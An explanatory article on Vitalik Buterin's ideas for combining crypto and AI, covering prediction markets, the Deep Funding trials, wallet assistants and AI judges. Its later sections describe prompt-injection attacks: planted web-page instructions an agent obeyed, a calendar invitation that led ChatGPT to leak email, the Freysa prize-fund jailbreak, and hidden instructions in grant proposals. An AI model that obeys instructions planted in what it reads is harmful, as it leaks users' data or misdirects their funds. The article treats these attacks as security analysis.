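# Vitalik Buterin on combining crypto and AI: four uses and their limits

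## The 2024 essay and its four roles for AI

Vitalik Buterin is a programmer and writer who devised Ethereum in 2013 and co-founded the project that built it. Ethereum is a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep in identical copies and extend block by block. According to *How AI Revolutionizes Ethereum, Another View on “AI+Blockchain”*, the body of an Ethereum block lists transactions, and its header contains a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of the previous block. Nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed, because the change would break every later link. Bitcoin, the biggest blockchain, mostly records payments. Ethereum, the second biggest, as Roberts notes in *Ethereum has long talked a big game* (2026), made smart contracts popular. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves money by fixed public rules. A decentralized autonomous organization,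 or DAO, is a group that runs its funds and votes through smart contracts.

On 30 January 2024 Buterin published the essay *The promise and challenges of crypto + AI applications*. People had asked him for years where AI and crypto, the field built around blockchains, could most usefully be combined. He had long replied that there were only a few specific applications. Vaguer answers were common, and they contrasted AI, which is opaque and concentrates power, with blockchains, which are transparent and distribute power.

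He said he changed that view because large language models and cryptography had both become much more powerful. A zero-knowledge proof now lets someone show that they did a computation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. Multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result together without any of them seeing all the data. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, so only the key holder can read the result. Running an AI model is a computation, often on private data, so all three techniques apply to AI, at least in principle.

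### The four roles

Buterin treats a blockchain system as a kind of game, with rules and payoffs, and sorts uses of AI by the AI's role in the game.

| Role | What the AI does | Buterin's rating | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player | Takes part in a system whose rewards ultimately depend on human input | Highest viability | A bot that trades in a prediction market |
| Interface | Helps a person understand the system and act as they intend | High potential, but with risks | A wallet assistant that warns of a scam |
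| Rules | Makes the system's binding decisions | Tread very carefully | An AI judge inside a smart contract |
| Objective | Is the thing that the system exists to build | Longer-term but intriguing | A DAO that pays people to train a shared model |

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability estimate. If a contract pays $1 and sells for 70 cents, traders put the chance at about 70%.

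By 2024, bots had been acting as AI players on blockchain exchanges for years, buying tokens where they were cheap and selling them where they were expensive. The rules role is attractive because ordinary smart contracts are bad at anything a programmer cannot reduce to a formula. *AI-Powered Ethereum*, a proposal on a forum for Ethereum researchers, would add an "AI Kernel" to Ethereum so that developers could build models into their contracts. One of its examples is a contract that has to determine who won a fantasy sports match-up.

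### One decision in all four roles

One of Buterin's examples of a question for an AI judge is whether work is acceptable under a work-for-hire contract. It is a good test of the whole scheme because the question changes with the AI's role. Suppose a client locks $500 in a smart contract to pay someone to translate a manual. The translator delivers, the client is unhappy, and the contract holds the money until it receives a yes or a no.

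When AI is a player, people still decide the outcome. A panel of human jurors might rule on the translation after AIs have bet on what the panel will say. An AI that misjudges the work loses its owner's stake, but it does not decide who gets the client's $500. Other AIs have a reason to look for its mistakes because they can profit by betting against it.

An AI interface helps one side of a transaction. It might compare the translation with the original for the client, point out two mistranslated safety warnings, and explain that the transaction on the screen would release the full sum. The client then decides whether to sign. Bad advice can cost the client a lot of money, but the translator and the next client can use other assistants.

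In the rules role, the smart contract sends the translation to a model and pays or withholds payment based on the model's answer, without a person checking it. The translator then only needs to produce a text that the model accepts, which may be quite different from one that would satisfy a reader. Every other contract that relies on that model would have the same weakness.

In the objective role, the system trains an AI rather than ruling on a dispute. A DAO might collect thousands of old translation disputes, including the one over the $500, pay people to label them, and train a model to assess new ones. Smart contracts determine who earns what for contributing and who may use the model, and cryptography keeps the clients' manuals private. People could later use the model as a player, an interface or a judge, but that is a separate choice.

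Buterin's roles differ in who makes the final decision and how far a mistake spreads before a person or a competing model can correct it. They are not types of AI, and one model could fill all four in the same week. His ratings for player, interface and rules closely follow these differences. The remaining rating, "longer-term but intriguing", is more about how far off the role is than how dangerous it is, so the table is not a single scale from safe to unsafe.

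The essay's central conflict is that cryptography is secure only when it is open to inspection, while an open AI model is easier to attack. Attackers use adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make a model give a wrong answer. In the translation case, a dishonest translator with a copy of the AI judge could privately test variations until one passed.

Scepticism about combining crypto and AI continued after Buterin changed his mind. In *Crypto and AI* (2025), one blogger compared most of the talk to "chainwashing", the earlier habit of forcing blockchains into whatever else was fashionable, but allowed that there might be at least three genuine overlaps: search and model training; automated dealings between agents on a blockchain, such as trading bots; and secure hardware for the computers that run blockchains or feed them data. Trading bots fit Buterin's role for AI as a player,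 and model training at least borders on his objective role, but the list does not include an AI judge. The two writers seem to agree fairly well on where the useful overlaps are, though they disagree about how much the field has to offer.

The essay is part of a larger programme that Buterin calls d/acc, which aims to speed up technologies that favour defence and spread power. He had set it out in November 2023 in *My techno-optimism*, which says the "d" can stand for "defensive", "decentralization" or "differential" and describes AI as fundamentally different from other technology. *d/acc* (2025), a progress report, counts prediction markets and zero-knowledge proofs in government ID among the year's advances, alongside open-source vaccines and cleaner indoor air. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* (2025), he also proposed legal liability for those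 who build, deploy and use AI, and a worldwide "soft pause" that could cut available computing power by 90–99%. By the standard of d/acc, a wallet that spots scams is clearly worth speeding up, but an AI judge that anyone can test attacks on favours the attacker.

### The restatement of February 2026

Buterin returned to the subject on 9 February 2026 in a post on X that linked to his 2024 essay. He was answering a suggestion that he "work on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can). According to *Vitalik's Ethereum x AI Vision*, a summary of the post, he took this as a compliment but objected to the phrase. He wanted to choose a direction, and to him the phrase suggested doing what somebody else would do two months later anyway, with the main difference being who ends up on top.

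ForkLog's *Buterin Envisions Future Alliance Between AI and Ethereum* (2026) reports that Buterin set two conditions for a good future with AI. The first is that people keep their freedom and power, which rules out a world where AI has retired everyone and one where an authoritarian elite has shut everyone else out for good. The second is that the world does not blow up, whether through a superintelligent AI or some more chaotic disaster. He held to both conditions through the year. In March, he sympathised in *AI With Us, Not Without Us* (2026) with people who feel uneasy about a future of gigantic identical data centres and no jobs. In November, he argued in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) against a plan for safety-minded AI companies to race ahead of their rivals and make their AI safe once they had a lead. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) summarises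 his alternative as public access to models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders.

The February post has four directions for joint work on Ethereum and AI.

Private use of AI means running models on one's own hardware and, where that isn't enough, using remote models anonymously. Zero-knowledge proofs would let users show that they have paid for remote calls without revealing who they are or whether two calls came from the same person. The user's software would also check any guarantees the server offers, such as a certificate from a trusted execution environment. This is hardware that hides a program's data from the outside and can attest to which program it is running.

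Buterin described his own attempt to live this way in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026). His laptop ran a model with 35 billion parameters at 90 tokens (roughly, word fragments) a second, and he found anything below 50 too annoying to use. The model wrote a flashcard app on the first try but failed at a harder piece of cryptographic code, even after many corrections. Buterin then gave the problem to Claude, Anthropic's remote model, which solved it at its first attempt. Private payment is therefore important to the plan, since even a determined user of local AI needs someone else's server for the hard tasks. Fully homomorphic encryption would hide the questions too, but Buterin thought this was still far away for language models. To stop abuse of anonymous calls, he suggested that a language model both sides had agreed on in advance could apply the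 provider's rules, and a smart contract could enforce the penalties.

An economic layer for AI agents would let AIs pay for one another's services, hire one another and put down deposits that they forfeit if they misbehave. It includes ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard that gives AI agents a shared identity and reputation system, and might in time include ways to resolve disputes on the blockchain. The layer is meant to make decentralized AI possible, because AIs with different owners need some way to deal with each other, while a company can coordinate its own AIs without a market. Buterin noted in his April post that around the start of 2026, AI moved from chatbots that answer questions to agents that work on a task for a long time with hundreds of tools. That shift probably helps explain why this direction appears in 2026.

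The cypherpunks, a movement of programmers who wanted cryptography to protect individuals from governments and corporations, hoped that people would verify rather than trust. Hardly anyone does, because nobody has time to read all the code they depend on. Buterin thinks a language model on the user's own machine could make this practical by reading the code for them. It could propose transactions without any third party's website, check what an application is actually asking the user to sign, audit smart contracts, and explain what a mathematical proof about a program does and does not guarantee.

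Scaling human judgement concerns markets and voting systems that work well in theory but demand too much attention from participants. In quadratic voting, for example, people buy votes with credits, and the number of credits needed is the square of the number of votes. One vote takes one credit and three votes take nine, which lets people register how much they care. Serious use of the system requires every voter to form a considered view on every item. Combinatorial auctions, in which people bid on bundles of goods, demand even more attention because the number of possible bundles grows so fast. Buterin claims that language models remove this limit and that many such ideas, some dating from 2014, deserve another try.

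These directions only partly match the roles in the 2024 essay. The economic layer is mostly the player role, with AIs earning and losing money under rules they did not set. Scaling human judgement is also the player role when AIs trade in a market, but an AI that helps a person decide how to vote is closer to an interface. Checking everything is the interface role, performed on the user's own machine. Private use fits least well, because the 2024 essay was mainly about work that AI could do within crypto, whereas private use applies cryptography to protect people who use AI for anything.

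Even the player and interface roles may soon overlap, since an agent that both advises its owner and trades for them fills both. In FintecDaily's *Vitalik新加坡演讲* (2026), a transcript of a speech in Singapore, Buterin predicts that AI will become the user interface and that applications in the usual sense may give way to agents dealing directly with each other on the blockchain.

Rules is the only role without a direction of its own. Dispute resolution comes closest, but it is one item within the economic layer, left for later, and Buterin did not assign the verdicts to an AI. The model that would police anonymous calls in his April post is an AI judge, though a small one with little money at stake. All this fits his earlier advice that builders tread very carefully, and does not amount to a retraction.

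The objective role is harder to judge. No direction is about building a shared model, but decentralized AI is the stated purpose of the economic layer, and private use draws on the same cryptography that a shared model would need. Buterin's emphasis may have been shifting. In his March 2026 Mumbai talk, *From Decentralized AI to CROPS AI*, he distinguished decentralized AI from AI that is censorship-resistant, open-source, private and secure, and he praised the progress of local models. Running a model on a good laptop can take a person a fair way towards such AI without a DAO.

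## AI as player: prediction markets and human juries

Arbitrage bots, which profit from price gaps between exchanges, are the oldest AI players. Nobody has to trust them, because they trade under the same rules as everyone else and their owners bear any losses. In his 2024 essay, Buterin treated these bots as the first of a much larger category. His next example was AIOmen, a demonstration in which AI agents trade on a prediction market called Omen.

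Prediction markets had long disappointed their supporters. Most questions attract little trading, and people who know the answer rarely bet unless a lot of money is involved. Buterin thought AI could change this because an AI costs less than $1 an hour to run. If someone offers a $50 subsidy for a market on a small question, human experts will ignore it, but thousands of AIs might compete for the money.

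### The $50 market

Suppose an expert needs two hours to research a question and charges $50 an hour, while an AI needs ten minutes and costs $1 an hour. Only the $1 rate comes from Buterin; the other three figures are assumptions. The expert's work costs $100, twice the $50 subsidy. The AI's work costs about 17 cents, so 300 AIs could study the question for a combined $50.

A trader usually can't collect the whole subsidy. The money typically funds an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell and loses money to traders who know more than the current price reflects. Many use a formula devised by the economist Robin Hanson, the logarithmic market scoring rule. Under this rule, the most the market maker can lose in a yes-or-no market is b × ln 2, where b is a number the sponsor chooses, so a $50 subsidy allows a b of about 72. Suppose the price implies a 50% chance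 and a trader correctly puts it at 80%. By moving the price to 80%, the trader earns an average of 72 × [0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5)], or about $14, which is far too little to cover $100 of research but many times more than 17 cents.

Once one AI has corrected a market's price, the next AI to reach the same conclusion earns nothing. But a builder whose model predicts well in general can earn small sums on a huge number of questions, and Buterin expected that to be the real incentive.

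Someone also has to rule on the outcome, and paying people to do it every time would use up a $50 budget. Buterin's solution was a series of escalating disputes, modeled on the prediction market Augur and the blockchain arbitration service Kleros. In the earlier example of the $500 translation, an AI might report that the work is acceptable and deposit $5 (the deposit amounts here are invented). If nobody objects, the translator gets paid. An AI that disagrees must deposit $10, the first side can reply with $20, and so on. Once the deposits reach $320, human jurors decide, and the losers' deposits go to the winners and the jury.

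Few cases should reach the jury, because an AI that expects to lose there has no reason to keep raising its deposit. The prospect of a jury ruling therefore influences disputes that jurors never see. The system needs a way for outsiders to contribute to deposits, or a rich party could win by raising its deposit beyond what a poor one can afford.

### Info finance and distilled judgement

In November 2024, Buterin named the broader idea "info finance" in *From prediction markets to info finance*. The approach is to start with a fact that someone wants to know, then design a market to elicit it from traders. People who never bet can benefit too. Buterin had paid little attention to the protests after Venezuela's 2024 election until he saw that Polymarket, a large blockchain prediction market, put the chance of Nicolás Maduro's fall at 23%, with more than $100,000 in bets. Maduro stayed in power,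 but Buterin thought the price had correctly signalled a serious challenge. He expected that with AI traders, even markets with $10 of trading would produce fairly good information.

Hanson had also proposed using markets to make decisions, a system called futarchy, which Buterin first wrote about in 2014. Suppose a DAO has to choose between grants A and B and wants to maximise M, the number of users in a year's time, in thousands. One contract pays $1 if the DAO chooses A. A second pays $M if it chooses A, and a third pays $M if it chooses B. If the first sells for $0.60, traders see a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B. If the other two sell for $30 and $16, traders expect M to be 30/0.6 = 50 under A and 16/0.4 = 40 under B, so the DAO picks A.

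Futarchy needs a number that everyone can check later, and many decisions don't have one. For these, Buterin would start with a process that a community trusts but finds slow and expensive, such as a careful jury. Traders bet on how the jury would rule on each question, but the jury rules on only a few. In a February 2025 essay, he presents this as a general method called distilled human judgement. AIs answer a large set of questions and earn money by matching a jury's answers to a small sample of them.

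If a social media site had a million questions about whether posts break its rules and sent 0.01% of them to juries at $1,000 each, it would pay for 100 juries. That would cost $100,000, or 10 cents a question, compared with $1 billion for sending every question to a jury.

The 10 cents doesn't include the AIs' pay. In one version of the scheme, the market refunds all bets on questions that the jury doesn't check. An AI that spends 17 cents on every question would then need to make about $1,700 on each of the 100 that the jury checks to break even. Builders can cut the cost by doing most of the work once, when they train the model. Another version settles unchecked questions according to whether the average price is closer to 0 or 1. Traders then get paid every time, but they have a reason to guess what other traders will do instead of what a jury would say.

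Random checks also do little to protect any single valuable question. A scammer who stands to gain $5,000 from a wrong answer would face a 1-in-10,000 chance of review. Buterin suggested also sending the jury some of the most heavily traded questions, which should help as long as someone trades against the scammer.

### Deep Funding

The most developed trial of distilled human judgement is Deep Funding, which divides credit among the open-source projects that Ethereum depends on. According to *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025), the first version covered about 30 direct dependencies and about 5,000 other projects that they rely on. AI models proposed weights for the whole network, while human jurors compared two projects at a time. Gitcoin's *deep funding visual guide* lists the pilot's budget as $170,000 for the projects and $80,000 for model builders. Half of the builders' money was for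 models that matched the jury, and half was for interesting open-source submissions.

The scoring rule compares ratios. If a juror says B deserves r times as much credit as A, a model that gives them weights of w_B and w_A receives a penalty of

(ln(w_B / w_A) − ln r)².

Suppose the juror says B deserves 3 times as much as A, and the AI's list implies 2 times as much. The penalty is (ln 2 − ln 3)², or about 0.16. A list that implied 6 would get 0.48, and so would one that implied 1.5, because each is wrong by a factor of two. A list that gave A twice as much as B would get 3.2. The model with the lowest total penalty wins.

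Human jurors were an unreliable standard. The 2025 analysis covers 611 comparisons by 51 jurors. When two jurors compared the same pair of minor dependencies, which varied a lot, they chose the same winner 89% of the time. For the major projects, they agreed only 63% of the time, or on about 38 of 60 pairs. Coin flips would agree on 30 on average.

The sizes of the ratios were even less reliable. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, an account by the developer of a later jury app, reports that jurors' median ratio was 5, but the set of weights that best fitted all their answers implied a median of only 1.8. One juror rated Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, 999 times as valuable as a tool called Remix. Once reconciled with the other answers, that comparison helped give Solidity roughly a quarter of all the funding, an effect the juror had no way of seeing at the time.

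One entry in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* suggests how much the jurors disagreed. Its builder fitted weights for 45 projects directly to 374 jury comparisons, and the average penalty on those same comparisons was still 4.22. If the logarithms are natural, as above, the typical error is nearly a factor of eight. Much of that error must come from jurors contradicting each other, and a better AI can't remove that part.

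The organisers ran the trial in late 2025 as both a contest and a market. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* reports that the contest drew 30 entries and that the winner's weights determined how the money was divided among 45 code repositories. In the market, traders bet more than $10,000 on their predictions. Of ten model builders who received trading subsidies, five made a profit and three made a small loss. The organisers supplied about $44,000 to keep the market liquid and got back about $38,000. They count the $6,000 difference as the price of the information, about $133 per repository, assuming that trading made the weights more accurate than the starting ones.

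The next round had $350,000 to distribute among 98 repositories. By the time of the organisers' update, it had attracted about 500 evaluations and only $1,500 in trades. With so little trading, the weights must have depended heavily on the model that set the opening prices. The organisers planned to settle the market after GG25, Gitcoin's following grants round.

In a related contest with an easier target, eleven models had 36 hours to predict how donors and matching funds would divide $1.5 million in an earlier Gitcoin round. According to *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*, the best model had an error of 0.016 and the worst 0.034, while random guesses would have an error of about 0.04. This is good evidence that models can predict the results of a grant round, but not that the round funded the right projects. In the replies, one reader doubted that funders wanted such simulated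 rounds.

In 2026, Buterin praised Deep Funding for rewarding merit and keeping people in control, according to Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs Gitcoin Deep Funding After GG23 Challenge Win*. But he thought its design belonged to a "stable era" because it assumes that a large community will agree to put its money through a single mechanism.

### A market without a true answer

Sreeram Kannan, the founder of the Ethereum project EigenLayer, raises a deeper objection, which is that "what is best to fund" never gets a true answer for a market to settle on. An election market works because officials eventually count the votes, but no event will ever reveal how much of the credit for Ethereum belonged to Solidity.

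Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, who designed the market version, accept this premise. In *Deep Funding*, they call a project's true weight w and say nobody can measure it in practice. The market instead pays out on the jurors' estimate, which on average equals w + b, where b is the jurors' shared bias. Traders who knew that bias would push the price to w + b. If the organisers keep the jurors' identities secret, traders can't predict the bias and should bet on w. The price could then be more accurate than a small jury, because traders have no reason to copy the random errors of individual jurors.

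I doubt that jurors' biases can stay secret for long, since contestants can study their earlier answers.

*Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* includes a model whose builder tuned it on 162 jury comparisons, which cut its error by about 12%. Adding measures of a project's popularity on GitHub made its predictions worse, and the builder concluded that jurors care more about a project's place in the architecture. The model's score is the same whether the jurors are right about this or just expressing their taste.

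A jury only partly answers Kannan. It gives the market a verdict to settle on, which is nearly enough for some questions, such as whether a translation is acceptable, because the answer depends largely on what competent readers think. But a whole jury can be wrong about the value of a software project. A grants committee can be wrong too, and it has to assess every project itself. Deep Funding could still be a way to apply expert opinion with less work, as long as nobody mistakes its weights for measurements of a project's value.

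### How AI traders have done

AI agents have kept trading on Omen since Buterin's essay. Olas' *Introducing the Agent Economy Explorer* (2026), from the project that builds them, dates their first trades to July 2023 and counts more than 14 million transactions by June 2026. Olas' *Q4 2025* (2025) reports accuracy of up to about 74% for selected agents. Those are the best cases, and an agent that accurate can still lose money. If it pays an average of 80 cents for $1 contracts, it loses an average of 6 cents on each.

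AI models have done worse in independent tests with real money. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, a large US prediction market, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Each lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of its money. One was up 15.5% in early February but finished down 20%. On Polymarket, where the models could search for their own markets, they lost an average of only 1.1% in a month, but that average includes a model that never traded. Newer models have since replaced all six, so these losses are a poor guide to what AI can do at the end of 2026.

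Some of the losses in such trials come from trading rather than forecasting. For an undergraduate thesis, Agha (2026) ran AI agents on Polymarket through 65 live wallets. The agents had a realised loss of 7.2% in 19 days, roughly offset by the value of bets still open. Most of the realised loss came from a bug that made them place aggressive bets when the language model had not produced an estimate. In *PredictionMarketBench*, Arora and Malpani (2026) found that an agent that trades too freely can lose heavily through fees and losing contracts. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) reports a preliminary test on past data in which better rules for choosing and sizing bets improved the results with the same forecaster.

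Most people lose money too. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) groups traders in Kalshi's election markets by number of trades. Those with more than 5,000 trades were 0.2% of users but accounted for 78.7% of the volume. They were the only group to make a profit, which was 1.5% of the money they traded. Many of them probably use software, but software can profit without forecasting well. *The Price Machine* quotes a March 2026 CoinDesk report that prediction-market bots had beaten people by reacting faster. This is arbitrage again, which adds little to what a reader learns from the price.

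None of these trials directly tests the $50 argument, which is about questions that people ignore. Olas' newer agent, Polystrat, can look for such markets on Polymarket. Insight Ghana's *AI agents prediction markets revolutionize trading* reports that more than 37% of Polystrat agents were in profit, compared with 7–13% of human traders. However, the article covers roughly the first month and relies on the maker's account. Trading as a whole remains very concentrated. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) examined 764,000 events on Polymarket and found that the top 1% accounted for 64% of the volume.

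In February 2026, Buterin complained that prediction markets had drifted towards short-term betting. The figures since then mostly support him. The Information reports that monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket grew from $151 million in March 2025 to about $20 billion by mid-2026. Radde (2026), in *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July*, attributes most of that summer's growth to sport. Gouker (2026), in *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings*, puts Kalshi's third-quarter volume at about $142 billion, including about $68 billion in parlays (bets that combine several outcomes). At the brokerage Robinhood, however, contracts on subjects other than sport rose from 15% of trading to about 30% in a single quarter.

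Cheap AI labour lowers the cost of answering a question, but somebody still has to want the answer enough to put up the $50. A market on whether a small website is a scam needs a sponsor because bettors won't fund it themselves, as they would a market on a football match.

### Agents that pay each other

AI players can also sell their work to one another. Olas describes trading agents on Omen that pay other agents, called prediction brokers, for forecasts. Olas' *Prediction Trader is Now Omenstrat* (2026) reports 10 million transactions between agents by January 2026. However, these agents belong to one project's marketplace, and dealing with unknown agents is harder.

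ERC-8004, the identity and reputation standard in Buterin's February 2026 plan, is meant for parties that don't know each other. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 with one registry of agents and another for customer feedback on them. The design also includes a registry for independent checks of an agent's work. A separate standard, x402, handles payments.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and review on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They counted more than 170,000 registered agents, but only about 12,000 (3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base) had a valid registration file and at least one working address where a customer could reach them. The registry for independent checks had not yet launched on any of the three blockchains.

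The reviews were worse, and an AI that wants to hire an unfamiliar agent can currently learn almost nothing from its score. Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, and 90.6% on Base, as probable Sybils, meaning fake identities under common control. Without their reviews, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base had no valid feedback. The median cost of posting a review on Ethereum was 5.5 cents. *AgentValve* (2026) notes that more than 98% of reviews across the three blockchains included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Requiring proof of payment would make fake reviews more expensive, though a fraudster could still pay their own agent.

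### Many traders, few models

A thousand AI traders may be less diverse than they look, even if they have different owners. Agha's trading system maintained about 500 agents that shared one language model, and Olas' traders can buy their forecasts from the same broker.

The value of a crowd depends on its members making different mistakes. If n forecasters have equally large errors and the correlation between any two is ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. If ρ were 0.6, for example, twelve AIs would be as good as 1.6 independent forecasters, and a thousand would be as good as 1.7. Adding more such AIs would hardly help, but adding a forecaster with different data or methods might help a lot.

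Combining models can still work. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which the combined forecasts of 12 language models rivalled those of a human crowd on a set of only 31 questions. Markets also give the best price to a trader who is right when everyone else is wrong. In Agha's simulated trades, agents made more money when their estimates were further from the market's. The danger is greater when agents act on the same mistake at once, and *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) lists the risk from shared decision rules and tools as an open problem.

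A human jury should catch mistakes that all the models share, but only if it reaches its own view. Verdict, the later Deep Funding jury app, showed jurors an AI's choice of winner and suggested ratio beside each comparison. Its developer built that AI on weights by David Gasquez, who had won the GG23 prediction contest. For minor dependencies, the app filled in the AI's weights and asked the projects' maintainers to correct them. Maintainers typically changed perhaps four to seven entries in a list of about 70. Jurors liked the help, and it made the maintainers' task much easier. But a model that resembles the app's AI is now more likely to match the jury, whether or not the model is right.

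## AI in wallets and AI as judge

The Deep Funding jurors who saw an AI's suggestion beside each comparison were using AI as an interface. In 2024, Buterin's main example of this use was the crypto wallet, the program that holds a person's keys and signs transactions with them. Nobody can reverse a signed transaction, and few people can read the computer code they sign.

MetaMask, the best-known Ethereum wallet, already warned users about known scam sites, and a rival called Rabby simulated each transaction to show which tokens would leave and enter the wallet. Buterin expected AI to improve on both. A language model could explain in plain words what an unfamiliar application does, and it could flag a token called BITCOIN selling for 4.5 cents as a fake. He thought that replacing the whole interface with AI was still too risky, but that AI advice inside an ordinary wallet was becoming practical.

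Buterin's main worry was that if an assistant comes with an open-source wallet, scammers get it too. If it catches 95% of scams in testing, a scammer can write 100 versions of a fake prize page, run them all through their own copy, and send the five that pass to a million people. The 95% catch rate doesn't protect those people. The assistant is more dependable against honest mistakes, such as an extra zero in a payment, because nobody designs those to get past it.

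### Limits on what an agent can do

AI agents made the problem worse, because a scammer who fools an agent may not need to fool its owner. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Buterin cites security researchers who had OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, summarise some web pages. One page contained instructions to download and run a program, and OpenClaw followed them. Roughly 15% of the OpenClaw add-ons that one group had seen contained malicious instructions.

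Buterin's own agent can read his messages and write to him, but it needs his confirmation to write to anyone else. He recommends the same arrangement for wallets. An agent might spend up to $100 a day without approval, while anything riskier would need approval from both the human and the model. The human could overrule the model only after a delay or with some extra effort.

If a person falls for 10% of scams and the model misses 10%, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both. But if scammers have refined their scams against the model until they get through, only the person can stop them, and the figure returns to 10%.

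A spending cap doesn't have this weakness, because it is an ordinary program and persuasive messages have no effect on it. With a cap of $100 a day, an attacker who controls the agent for 30 days can take at most $3,000. MetaMask now offers a wallet in which AI agents trade within limits the user sets. For developers who build their own agent wallets, MetaMask suggests caps per transaction and per day, a list of approved contracts and tokens, a trial run before signing, and human approval for unusual activity.

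Buterin now favours running the assistant on the user's own machine, which keeps the user's finances private and stops a company from slanting the advice. This does little to stop scammers from practising against the assistant, since they can download the same open-weight model. Buterin would like many groups to maintain scam detectors built on different principles, which would help as long as the detectors made different mistakes.

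Contract code allows a stronger check. A model can write a mathematical proof that, say, a contract never pays out more than people have deposited, and a conventional program can verify the proof. A scammer who fools the model still can't get a false proof past that program. But the user depends on the model to choose a statement worth proving.

### AIs that vote for their owners

In February 2026, Buterin suggested that people could have personal AIs vote for them in DAOs, based on what the AIs had learned from their past actions. Most DAO members rarely vote, which leaves decisions to a few large token holders. He did not propose putting one AI in charge, and that month he called "AI becomes the government" a dystopian idea. In a March talk, he added that a person's AI could run inside a sealed computation, read an organisation's secrets, and output only its decision. Large groups could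 then vote on matters they currently have to leave to a few insiders.

A post on the Ethereum research forum, *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, accepts Buterin's diagnosis but objects to having a machine interpret people's values when they could express them directly. It promotes BeTrueCore, a voting system still at the concept stage, in which people cast secret ballots and AI has read-only access. The objection is reasonable, since past behaviour is a poor guide to a new question, and someone who never looks at their AI's votes cannot correct it. But BeTrueCore would have each participant make seven decisions a day, and Buterin was trying to solve a shortage of attention.

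Grant applicants could also manipulate personal AIs through the proposals they write. Hidden instructions in a proposal might sway one vote if members use different models, but thousands if they all use the same one. An AI that asked its owner about large or unusual grants would limit the damage.

### Why an AI judge is hard to secure

If a wallet assistant makes a mistake, its owner has a chance to notice. An AI judge's decision determines where the money goes, so Buterin's 2024 argument against using AI as the rules of a system is much stricter. Applied to the $500 translation, the argument is as follows.

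If the judge is a closed model, the client and translator can't inspect it and have to trust the company that runs it, so the blockchain adds very little. If the model is open, a dishonest translator can practise fooling a copy, then use what worked on the real judge, which receives only a single, ordinary-looking submission.

Bankless, a crypto publication, describes a partial answer to the first problem. The operator posts a deposit along with the model's encrypted result, and anyone who doubts the result can have independent verifiers rerun the model inside secure hardware. If the outputs differ, the operator loses the deposit. Matching outputs show that the promised model produced the verdict, but the model could still be biased or contain a hidden backdoor.

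Another idea is to use cryptography to hide the model while proving that it ran correctly, though this takes a lot of computation. Hiding the model isn't enough, because attackers can practise on a substitute, as Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow showed in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016). They sent 800 queries to image classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, trained their own model to imitate the answers, and crafted images that fooled the imitation. These images also fooled Amazon's classifier 96% of the time and Google's 89%. Query limits, which are possible in the iris-scanning identity project World, slow attackers down but don't help if a similar model is available elsewhere.

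Those were simple classifiers of handwritten digits, but attacks on language models transfer too. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a contest in which people tried 1.8 million times to make 22 AI agents break their rules. Only about 3% of attempts worked, yet nearly every agent failed on most of the forbidden behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts. Successful attacks often worked on other models, and bigger and more capable models were not much safer.

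Special defences have not held up well either. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Attackers who adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, a single attempt to plant instructions in material the model was reading succeeded about 5% of the time. The success rate rose to about a third with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Stronger models released since then may well have lower rates, but an attacker with a copy of the AI judge can make all the failed attempts in private.

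### The exchange of September 2025

In September 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT connect to tools such as email and calendars. According to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto*, Eito Miyamura, the founder of EdisonWatch, soon demonstrated an attack that needed only the victim's email address. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation containing instructions for the AI. When the victim asks ChatGPT to look at their calendar, it reads the instructions, even if the victim hasn't accepted the invitation, then searches their email and leaks what it finds.

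ChatGPT asked for confirmation before using the tools, but Miyamura pointed out that people get tired of deciding and click "confirm" automatically. Buterin's two-approval wallet has the same problem, which is a good reason to ask for approval rarely.

Buterin responded that if people used an AI to hand out funding, applicants would put jailbreaks (inputs that make a model ignore its rules) plus "gimme all the money" in as many places as they could. He preferred info finance, with competing models and a human jury.

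In November 2024, players of a game called Freysa paid to send messages to an AI with instructions never to release its prize fund. One player eventually got it to pay out. HackQuest, a site that hosts developers' projects, puts the prize at $47,000. Because the game invited attacks, it is weak evidence of how often they succeed, but a fund that gives out grants would attract the same people.

Sreeram Kannan replied that developers would solve jailbreaks fairly quickly. They had not done so by the time of the Opus 4.5 results two months later. Kannan could still be right in the longer run, but an AI judge needs an extremely low failure rate. If one attempt in 1,000 works and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

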